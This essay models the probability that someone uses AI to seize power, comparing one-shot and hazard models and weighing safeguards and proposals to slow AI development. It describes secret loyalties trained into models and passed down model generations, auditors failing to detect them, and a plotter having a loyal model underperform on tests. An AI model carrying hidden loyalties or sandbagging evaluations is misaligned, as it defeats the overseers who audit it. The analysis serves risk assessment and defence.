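If an actor could have tried to seize power for ten years and did not, forecasters can almost rule them out as a threat. Ten years without an attempt are very little evidence about an actor who lacked the ability, such as the head of an AI company before AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. Forecasters should therefore count only the years since the actor gained the ability, and if it arrived gradually, they should give the early years little weight. Belkin and Schofer's warning about the quiet decades in France and Syria applies here too.

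Beger and colleagues make a similar calculation for countries. They multiply the hazard rate a country would have if it were at risk by the probability that it is at risk, and call the product the conditional hazard. In their example, a forecaster's view of whether Mali is "cured" of coups should be different 240 months after the last one than after 24. They also warn that analysts who lump the countries at risk together with the immune ones will underestimate the risk and overestimate how fast it declines over time.

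In the example, ten quiet years make it less likely that the disposed actor exists, but if he does, he is as dangerous as on the first day. Good evidence that he had been planning a seizure, such as an order to train a hidden loyalty into a model, would remove most of the reassurance from those years, and the relevant rate would again be close to 0.3 a year.

Quiet years are also less informative if attempts are hard to see. If observers would notice only one attempt in ten, three years without a visible attempt would only lower the 10% suspicion to 9.2%. This could be realistic for a secret loyalty, since the most important part of the attempt takes place inside a training run. Patience has a similar effect. Someone who expects much better AI in two years has a good reason to wait even if he is disposed to seize power, so we would expect no attempt before then either way.

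Evidence from quiet years applies to the person in charge during them, so when a company's chief executive retires after ten quiet years, the estimate for his successor starts again at 10%, unless the same board chose both of them for their restraint. If disposition is redrawn at every opportunity with a known q, the forecaster learns nothing from quiet years, because each draw is independent of the last. He can learn from them only if he is unsure of q.

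### When the choice hardly matters

If forecasters agree on how long the window will last, either model can reproduce the other's answer, and the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Small disagreements about the length change the answer only a little. At a hazard of 3.5% a year, a four-year window gives a total risk of 13% and a six-year window gives 19%. Setting each of Davidson's steps at 30% or at 50% gives a wider range, 9% to 25%, so forecasters who roughly agree on the window would do better to spend their time on the steps than on the choice of model.

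The models also give similar results when there is one actor with a fixed disposition and either failure removes him or his first try is very likely to succeed. With s at 90%, even unlimited retries raise P only from 9% to 10%.

A longer window makes little difference if an actor disposed to seize power would try early in it. At a rate of 0.3 attempts a year, the chance that he has tried is 78% after five years and 95% after ten. If there is a 10% chance that the actor is disposed to try, extending the window from ten years to twenty raises the overall chance of an attempt only from 9.5% to 10%. This assumes that he is able to try from the start and that nobody new takes his place.

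When the annual rate is very low, a longer window adds little risk in absolute terms. Davidson's figure without AI, about 0.07% a year, gives 0.3% over five years and 0.7% over ten. Doubling the window still roughly doubles the risk, but a government may treat both figures alike unless it thinks a permanent seizure would be so bad that a few tenths of a percentage point are worth acting on.

None of these conditions holds if the window could last either five years or twenty, several companies and successive presidents each have a chance to seize power, and a failed attempt can go unnoticed. At 3.5% a year, the hazard model then gives a total probability of 16% to 50% over the window, depending on its length, while the one-shot model gives 16% for any length.

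## Is the AI transition one moment, a series of chances or a lasting exposure?

How much the two models differ depends on how many opportunities for a seizure arise and how long each lasts. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A few people could get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Someone could train AI systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve that person. Or leaders could openly replace their staff and soldiers with AI that obeys only them.

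| Mechanism | What opens the opportunity | When it comes again | What closes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive access | One project gets far ahead and a few people control its best systems | With each new lead | Rivals catch up, or the project shares its systems |
| Secret loyalties | AI can do the training work with few people watching | With each new generation of models | An audit finds the loyalty, or the user replaces the systems |
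| Open loyalty to a leader | A government or army replaces people with AI that obeys one office | It stays open while the systems are in service | New rules about whom the systems obey |

(The table is an interpretation. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms but do not compare their timing.)

### How long does an exclusive lead last?

An exclusive lead is the case closest to a single moment. The first company to automate all of AI research might pull far ahead. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after that. If that happened, a rival four months behind would be as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT. But the rival could catch up by automating its own research, so a leader who wanted to exploit the lead would have to decide within months. The one-shot model fits this case well because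 one person makes one decision before a deadline.

Whoever leads in AI may be able to delay the deadline by extending their lead. Davidson and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their work. A government that merged all AI development into one project could stay ahead for many years.

So far, leads have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what they can do. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and July 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three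 months.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, followed by o1 in December. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record at the end of March 2025, so on this list OpenAI led for six and a half months. Google DeepMind then led for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3. It is uncertain whether o3 really overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the margins of error on their scores overlap.

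The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. The gap looks wider when calculated from the points, because the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024 and would need about seven months to gain 8. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, even the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

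If the lead keeps changing hands like this once AI is powerful enough for a coup, the transition will be a series of chances, and the risk will depend heavily on how many different people hold the lead. The previous section assumed a 10% chance that an actor is disposed to try and a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds. With those values, the chance of a seizure would be 58% if 17 leads each went to a different person. It would be 27% if the same three company leaders shared the 17 leads, each with a fixed disposition and free to retry. Three may be the more realistic number, since Davidson and colleagues note that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a demanding benchmark.

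None of the 17 leads was an opportunity for a coup, because none of these models could replace an army. A lead of the same length could also give a much larger advantage later. If three years of progress took four months, nine times the recent pace, a company seven weeks ahead would be ahead by more than a year of recent progress.

### What public rankings leave out

Epoch AI can only rank models it can test, and companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. When *AI-Enabled Coups* came out in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what those internal models could do. OpenAI had demonstrated o3 in December 2024, about four months before its release, so it already had some version of o3 during the 16 days when Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index before o3 overtook it. If unreleased models are counted, the lead may never have changed hands, or Google DeepMind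 may also have had something better in private. The public record cannot show whether the real leads are longer or shorter than seven weeks.

Someone planning a coup would also have a reason to hide his lead. Davidson and colleagues suggest that he could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

A company can take the lead in AI before any one person inside it has better access than his colleagues. In 2025 many employees could use versions of the newest models with few safety restrictions, and Davidson and colleagues expect companies to limit this access as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive might exempt himself by arguing that he needs the model for his work. His own opportunity to seize power would start when his colleagues lost access, which could be well after his company took the lead.

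Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of exclusive access. In April 2026 the company announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme had already been using it to find and fix bugs before the model's public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

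For a time, a company and the partners it chose had a powerful hacking tool that others lacked. They used it for defence. Davidson and colleagues recommend this because a plotter could otherwise use the same capability to hack military AI. But we cannot tell from the number of disclosures how many vulnerabilities remain, or whether any were in military systems. The next model may also find flaws that this one missed, so every large advance in hacking ability could bring a similar head start.

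Davidson doubts that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He told AXRP that the most obvious way for a head of state to use it would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the armed forces. Otherwise the leader might need a few automated factories to build weapons that could defeat the existing army, which would require much more capable AI. A lead of a few months could still be dangerous if somebody used it to create a longer-lasting opportunity.

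### Secret loyalties and the chain of models

Someone must first build a secret loyalty into a model, and the loyalty must later reach systems that can use force. Each new model gives a company's leader another chance to do the first. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can hide goals of its own. An AI acting alone would have to work out how to pass tests it had never seen, while a plotter could set a million AI systems to work on the problem.

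The chain of models also gives auditors several chances to catch the plotter. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 20% chance of finding the loyalty in each generation. It would then survive two generations 64% of the time, but five only 33% of the time. Starting with many models helps a plotter, but each later model that has to inherit the loyalty makes him more likely to be caught.

Auditors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty might fall over successive generations of AI systems. Davidson and colleagues think a loyalty would be much easier to pass on than to create, because systems that already had it would help build the next generation. Auditors also need enough access. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, but the teams that could examine its training data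 found it.

Once secretly loyal AI systems control weapons, the danger is continuous rather than a series of separate chances. Davidson and colleagues point out that the person these systems serve could order a coup at any time. In the hazard model, the hazard rate would jump when the systems were deployed and stay high until someone discovered the loyalty or the army retired the systems.

One of their fictional scenarios combines these different timings. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside has AI good enough to notice, and the military deploys drones and tanks with the same secret loyalty. Reeves acts when the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, and combat robots surround the White House. A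 forecaster who considered only that last day would see one decision and miss the earlier events that mostly decided the outcome.

### Armed forces that obey one office

An army can become a lasting danger even if nobody hides anything. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, rising tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. Some of the robots would therefore obey an illegal order, and this flaw would remain after the crisis had passed.

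A robot army remains after the president who introduced it has left office, so even an entirely trustworthy president could leave his successors able to stage a coup. If each president had a 3% chance of using the army to seize power (an invented figure), the risk over ten presidents would be 26%.

Human soldiers can decide during a constitutional crisis whom to support. Davidson argued on AXRP that once AI runs the military, its design will already determine whom it supports, whether or not anyone chose this deliberately. Later governments could change the design, unless the person who benefits from it can stop them.

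People who study existential risk also disagree about how long a new technology stays dangerous. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, one commenter compared two ways a sailor can fall off a boat. He can slip over the side at any moment, so his risk grows with the length of the voyage. He can also fall while putting up the sail, which he only has to do once. The commenter thought most of the danger from AI was of the second kind.

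The commenter then supposed that putting up the sail carries a 50% risk, that the voyage is otherwise safe, and that nobody knows in which century the crew will try. Under a standard rule for events with no track record, the chance that they try in the next century is one in three, so the risk for that century is about 17%. If they don't try, the chance falls to one in four for the following century, and so on. The danger is not clearly over after any given century, but the total risk never exceeds 50%. Someone looking only at the risk per century could mistake this for a danger that never ends.

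Another commenter gave nuclear weapons as a counterexample. Their invention was a transition too, but it created a permanent danger that rises and falls with international politics. The risk from AI might likewise settle at about 1% instead of falling close to zero. The first commenter agreed that nuclear risk is mostly a state risk, and added that a freak wave could wash a sailor overboard while he was still putting up the sail. A third commenter replied that the estimated area nuclear weapons could destroy has shrunk, so in the long run even this danger may look like a transition.

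For power seizure, a short exclusive lead poses a brief risk, like putting up the sail, while a robot army that obeys one person poses a lasting one, like nuclear weapons. If such an army left a 1% annual risk of a seizure, the cumulative risk would be about 10% after a decade and 63% after a century. But the danger comes from whom the robots obey, so it could end while the army still had them if orders had to go through several officials and the head of state could not remove that requirement.

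### The United States and established autocracies

Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup "in the fullness of time". The phrase sets no deadline, which suggests a lasting exposure.

Davidson sees soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution as a strong barrier to an executive coup in the United States. The risk would rise as machines replaced those soldiers, and could fall again if people designed the machines to respect the same limits. An autocrat can more easily prevent such limits and can keep adding loyal systems year after year. Davidson said the situation in autocracies sometimes felt "a bit hopeless", but he hopes that other people who still have some power there will see the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler. Democracies could refuse to sell powerful AI to autocracies, but he worries that this would only delay the problem, because China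 will eventually develop its own and sell it to other autocracies.

Even in an autocracy, the risk need not be the same every year. If a ruler is certain to take the opportunity when it comes, the only uncertainties are when he will have AI he can rely on and whether he will still be in power then. His country might have decades of low risk, then a short period in which the seizure is almost certain. A forecaster unsure when that period will come would still spread the risk over many years, as with the sail.

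It may also be hard to say what has been seized. Davidson remarked that in China, AI might simply entrench the existing system. The ruler would no longer depend on officials and soldiers, a large change, but he would hold the same office.

### When nobody can date the attempt

Democracies can also become authoritarian too gradually for anyone to agree on a date. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Some might call a point near the end an executive coup, but he thinks that concept is much fuzzier than a military coup. A one-shot model could treat the whole process as one long attempt, while a hazard model could date the seizure to the first year in which, say, the courts could no longer enforce a ruling against the president. Either choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but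 forecasters could work with it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another kind of gradual danger. She calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive", because an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

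She writes about existential catastrophe, but similar damage could also make it easier to seize power. Davidson and colleagues expect job losses and new political divisions to make coups more likely. They also worry that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

In a hazard model, the probability of a seizure accumulates even if the danger is the same every year, but in Kasirzadeh's account the damage accumulates, so the danger itself grows. Suppose the annual rate is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year. The chance of a seizure is 14% after five years and 42% after ten, so doubling the window triples the risk. At a constant rate, the risk would not quite double. Years without a seizure are also less reassuring when the danger grows, because damage may be building up during them.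 The general hazard formula can represent all this if the forecaster knows how fast the rate rises, but Kasirzadeh gives no figure for this and allows for partial recoveries.

There may be no triggering event. In December 2025, Hadshar described to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi how power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. She does not expect Americans to lose the vote, but in her scenario small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state benefits wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes.

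Hadshar sees this as a mixture of deliberate power grabs, growing economic inequality and a declining ability to understand what is going on, each of which worsens the others. She thinks powerful people will most likely work towards such an outcome on purpose, though their individual steps might be ordinary business deals and election campaigns.

Neither model works well for this scenario, because it contains no clear attempt or seizure. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that a country will be in this condition on a given date, without saying when it got there. He would also have to allow for recovery, since voters, courts or rival elites might win their power back. If *u* is the annual rate at which a country falls into the condition and *r* the rate at which it recovers, then

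P = u / (u + r) × (1 − exp(−(u + r)T))

If *u* is 3% and *r* is 10% (both invented figures), P is 21% after 20 years and never rises above 23%. If recovery is impossible, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary hazard formula. P is then 45% after 20 years and keeps rising towards 100%. P therefore depends heavily on *r*, which AI might lower even if nobody seizes power. Today people can resist a small elite by refusing to work, and Hadshar expects them to lose that leverage if AI can do their jobs.

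## What does each model imply for the pace of AI development and for safeguards?

The hazard model gives governments a reason to shorten the period of risk, and faster AI progress might do that. But if the danger comes from the advance in AI itself, faster progress may make no difference or may increase the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same problem for catastrophes that would end human civilisation. It concludes that faster technological progress typically lowers the long-run risk or leaves it unchanged, but that this depends on where the risk comes from and how governments respond.

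### When the danger depends on the level of technology

In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. A new level can be more dangerous than the last, for example because people learn to engineer viruses, or less dangerous because they develop vaccines, but the rate never quite reaches zero. Technology keeps advancing without limit, so the world passes through each level exactly once. The chance of surviving for good is exp(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up level by level instead of year by year:

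X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent there per unit of technology. Doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent in it and therefore its contribution to X. The acceleration may look reckless at the time because the annual risk rises sooner, but people also leave the dangerous levels sooner.

A permanent halt is the worst policy in this model because the hazard rate stays constant, so a catastrophe eventually happens however low the rate is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The annual risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster.

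(Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not discuss power seizure, and none of the researchers named here has applied their model to it. The applications below are illustrative arithmetic.)

Suppose the dangerous period begins when AI can replace soldiers and ends when AI-assisted auditors can reliably find hidden loyalties. If that period lasts five years, with the 3.5% annual risk used earlier, doubling the pace of AI development cuts the chance of a seizure from 16% to 8%.

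This works only if faster AI progress also brings the safeguards forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², that shrinks over time regardless of technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

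Laws and military procedures may well develop at a pace that doesn't depend on AI progress. Suppose a country will have lasting safeguards in 2036, however fast AI improves. If AI makes a seizure feasible in 2031, the window lasts five years and the chance of a seizure is 16%. The chance rises to 22% if faster progress opens the window in 2029, and falls to 7% if slower progress opens it in 2034. Davidson and colleagues worry about the fast case, because AI good enough for a coup could arrive before anyone has worked out rules that prevent one with tolerable drawbacks.

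Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a government that chooses how much to give up for safety. Their hazard rate becomes

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that put all its new wealth into safety would become safer. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the government eventually spends heavily on safety, and the hazard rises and then falls. Under this policy there is some chance of surviving for good only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra unit of it. Faster growth then helps in another way, by bringing forward the years in which safety spending is high.

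This part of the argument applies poorly to power seizure. It relies on a government that fears extinction and wants to prevent it, whereas a head of state who is thinking of taking over does not want to fund safeguards against himself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that bad enough policy can overturn their result.

### When the danger comes from the advance itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well. Leaving policy aside, they multiply the rate by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly it responds to speed. The total becomes

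X = k × ∫ A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed through a given stretch multiplies the risk from that stretch by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 0, where only the level matters, this halves the risk. At ζ = 1 the risk is unchanged, and at ζ = 2 it doubles.

The middle case matches what the economist Charles Jones calls Russian roulette. Each new technology is like a pull of the trigger, and developing technologies faster doesn't change the risk from any one of them. In this case, halting development would remove the danger rather than make disaster certain.

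A one-shot model of power seizure resembles this case because it gives the same probability whether the decisive moment comes in 2030 or 2040. But speed might still change *a* or *s*. If a company made three years of progress in four months, its leader would have a larger advantage over everyone else than if it took three years. An army that bought robots in a hurry would also have less time to test whom the robots obeyed. Both effects are reasons to think ζ is above 1 for some routes, though nobody has measured it.

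### A race between a seizure and safeguards

So far the window has had a fixed length. Suppose instead that lasting safeguards arrive at an uncertain date, at a constant rate c. The chance that neither safeguards nor a seizure has come by time t is exp(−(h + c)t). Multiplying this by h, the rate of seizures, and adding up over all future time gives the chance that a seizure comes first:

P = h / (h + c)

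If h is 0.035 and c is 0.2, so that safeguards take five years to arrive on average, P is 15%. The effect of faster AI progress depends on whether it raises h or c.

| Effect of faster AI progress | h | c | Chance that a seizure comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.035 | 0.2 | 15% |
| Doubles only the arrival of safeguards | 0.035 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Doubles only the rate of seizures | 0.07 | 0.2 | 26% |
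| Doubles both | 0.07 | 0.4 | 15% |

The formula turns a hazard into a single probability, P, with no time period attached. If both rates double, everything happens in half the time, but P stays the same because it depends only on whether a seizure or the safeguards come first. A forecaster who gives a single probability without a time period may have this kind of race in mind. Davidson's 10% would then mean that safeguards arrive at nine times the rate of seizures.

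Dates matter again if the ratio between the rates changes over time. If nobody starts work on safeguards until the window opens, and none can arrive in the first two years, P rises from 15% to 21%. If work starts two years before the window opens, and can finish before then at the same rate of 0.2 a year, the window has a 33% chance of never opening, and P falls to 10%.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

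The head start is the best argument for slowing AI development to reduce the risk of power seizure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In the example above, two extra years lower P by a third, provided people are already building safeguards during those years.

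A slowdown after the window has opened is less certain to help. It would lower the risk if it kept *h* from rising while legislators and auditors caught up. But if defenders were relying on better AI to find hidden loyalties, slower progress could halve *c* without changing *h*, which would raise P from 15% to 26%.

How people use the extra time also matters. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he now has in mind for a slowdown: better operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Testing and interpretability would help auditors look for secret loyalties. The effect of alignment is less clear, since obedient AI also helps a plotter. None of the four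 would determine how many officials must approve an order to a robot army. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did name power concentrating in one person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly, along with loss of control to AI.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. It proposes five principles for legislation. One is an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which gives researchers time to examine a new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期*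 (2026).

Such a wait could obstruct two routes to a seizure. At 60 to 90 days, it would be longer than the median lead of about seven weeks on Epoch AI's index, so rivals would often have time to catch up before the leading company could use its new model to get further ahead. Auditors could also examine each model before it could pass a secret loyalty on to the next. But the wait would not stop a chief executive from using the new model for other things, such as planning a coup.

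The other main proposals set limits by capability or by risk. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's sequel, calls for companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before AI passes each of a series of capability thresholds. This treats the transition as a series of dangerous steps. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a maximum level of risk that independent assessors would enforce. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month.

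Such a limit caps the hazard rate but not the total risk. At exactly 1% a month, the risk is 11% over one year and 45% over five. To keep the five-year risk at 10%, regulators would have to set the limit at about 0.18% a month. They could also cap the total risk for the whole period, which would give companies a reason to shorten it.

Some critics want to go further than any of these proposals. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If only AI above the banned level is useful for a coup, the window never opens. If AI below that level is already useful enough for a coup, a ban could hold the country at a dangerous level indefinitely, much like the permanent halt in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. People could still close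 the window by other means, such as changing who commands military AI.

Slowing AI could also concentrate power directly. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers the objection, but he also wants governments to consider limited exemptions from competition law so those companies can cooperate on safety. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, defends pacing but accepts that it gives some group of people a way to steer the world's path, and that there are reasons to worry about this.

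A president who controlled the agency that approves training runs could hold back every company except one loyal to him. Slower progress would then come with a higher *h*. The law could reduce this danger by letting courts review the agency's decisions and giving outside evaluators the right to publish their findings.

### One check or lasting protection

If all the danger falls on one decision, a single good check is enough. A government about to put its first robot soldiers into service could have several independent teams try to plant a secret loyalty in them, and refuse to deploy them if any team succeeded. A safeguard that stopped 90% of seizures at that moment would cut a 16% risk to 1.6%.

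In the hazard model, the same check reduces the risk much less unless its protection lasts. The table shows the chance of a seizure over five years at a starting rate of 3.5% a year.

| Safeguard | Chance of a seizure |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16% |
| Stops 90% of seizures for one year, then lapses | 13% |
| Stops 90% at first, but loses half its effect every year | 12% |
| Stops 50% throughout | 8% |
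| Stops 90% throughout | 2% |

A mediocre safeguard that lasts is therefore better than an excellent one that soon wears off. Audits may become less effective as AI gets better at hiding loyalties, so auditors would have to keep improving their methods and repeat the tests on every new model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a cheap way to make one audit last longer. A company can take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and keep copies in several safe places, so that people can later check that nobody has altered the model. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the original audit missed.

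Anders Sandberg argues in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that people should reduce state risks as early as possible. An early cut in the hazard rate raises the chance of surviving to a given date more than an equal cut made later, because it applies for longer. In the five-year example, halving the rate from the start reduces the total risk as much as eliminating it from the halfway point.

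For transition risks, Sandberg advises taking a risky step early if it lowers the risks that follow, provided that going early doesn't make the step itself more dangerous. If the step does nothing to lower later risks, people may want to put it off indefinitely. Deciding whom military AI must obey could be a step worth taking early. A president might try to use the decision to increase his own power, but once limits on whom the AI obeys are in place, every later year is safer. The decision is probably also less dangerous if made early, while the armed forces still depend on people who can refuse to go along with him.

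### What the recommended safeguards change

Davidson and colleagues group their recommendations into rules, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people power over AI. The table sorts them by their likely main effect instead. (The sorting is an interpretation.)

| Recommendation | What it mainly lowers | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup | Ability | A plotter has to find or build a model without these rules |
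| Security that binds senior executives too | Ability | Nobody can change a model alone |
| Several suppliers and commanders for military AI | Ability | No one person controls enough of the army |
| Limits on access to models without guardrails | Disposition | Leaders are less likely to come across an easy plan |
| Published information, usage logs and protection for whistleblowers | Disposition | A plotter expects somebody to notice |
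| Audits for secret loyalties | Ability and time at risk | Auditors block a loyalty, or end one already in place |
| Shared access to the best AI | Ability and time at risk | Others can resist, and exclusive leads end sooner |

Most of the recommendations reduce the ability to seize power, which is sensible because it is hard to tell which leaders would like to do so. The same measures may also affect the disposition of leaders who would act only on a clear opportunity. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who considers a coup only after an AI without guardrails points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve his goals, and drafts a plan that lets him deny serious wrongdoing. Without access to such a model, he may never seriously consider a coup. Davidson and colleagues believe removing easy opportunities could prevent most attempts, even if a determined plotter could get around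 the safeguards.

Lowering the odds that any one attempt succeeds does less to stop a determined leader who can keep trying. Usage logs and whistleblowers are important here because they make him more likely to lose his position after a failed attempt. Davidson and colleagues warn that once AI controls weapons, a single harmful response could be enough for a catastrophe, so logs offer weaker protection in that case.

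Shortening the time at risk lowers the overall risk only in a hazard model. In that model, halving all three of the attempt rate, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the time at risk would lower the 16% risk to about 2%.

Safeguards also need to be hard to remove for the people they restrain. An AI company can adopt an internal policy quickly, but its chief executive can drop it just as quickly. A law takes longer to pass and is harder to remove. Davidson and colleagues see contracts between companies and governments as a promising middle option, because a government cannot change the terms of service on its own. They also recommend safeguards that add little burden, because a leader will find it harder to justify removing a security check that hardly slows anyone's work.
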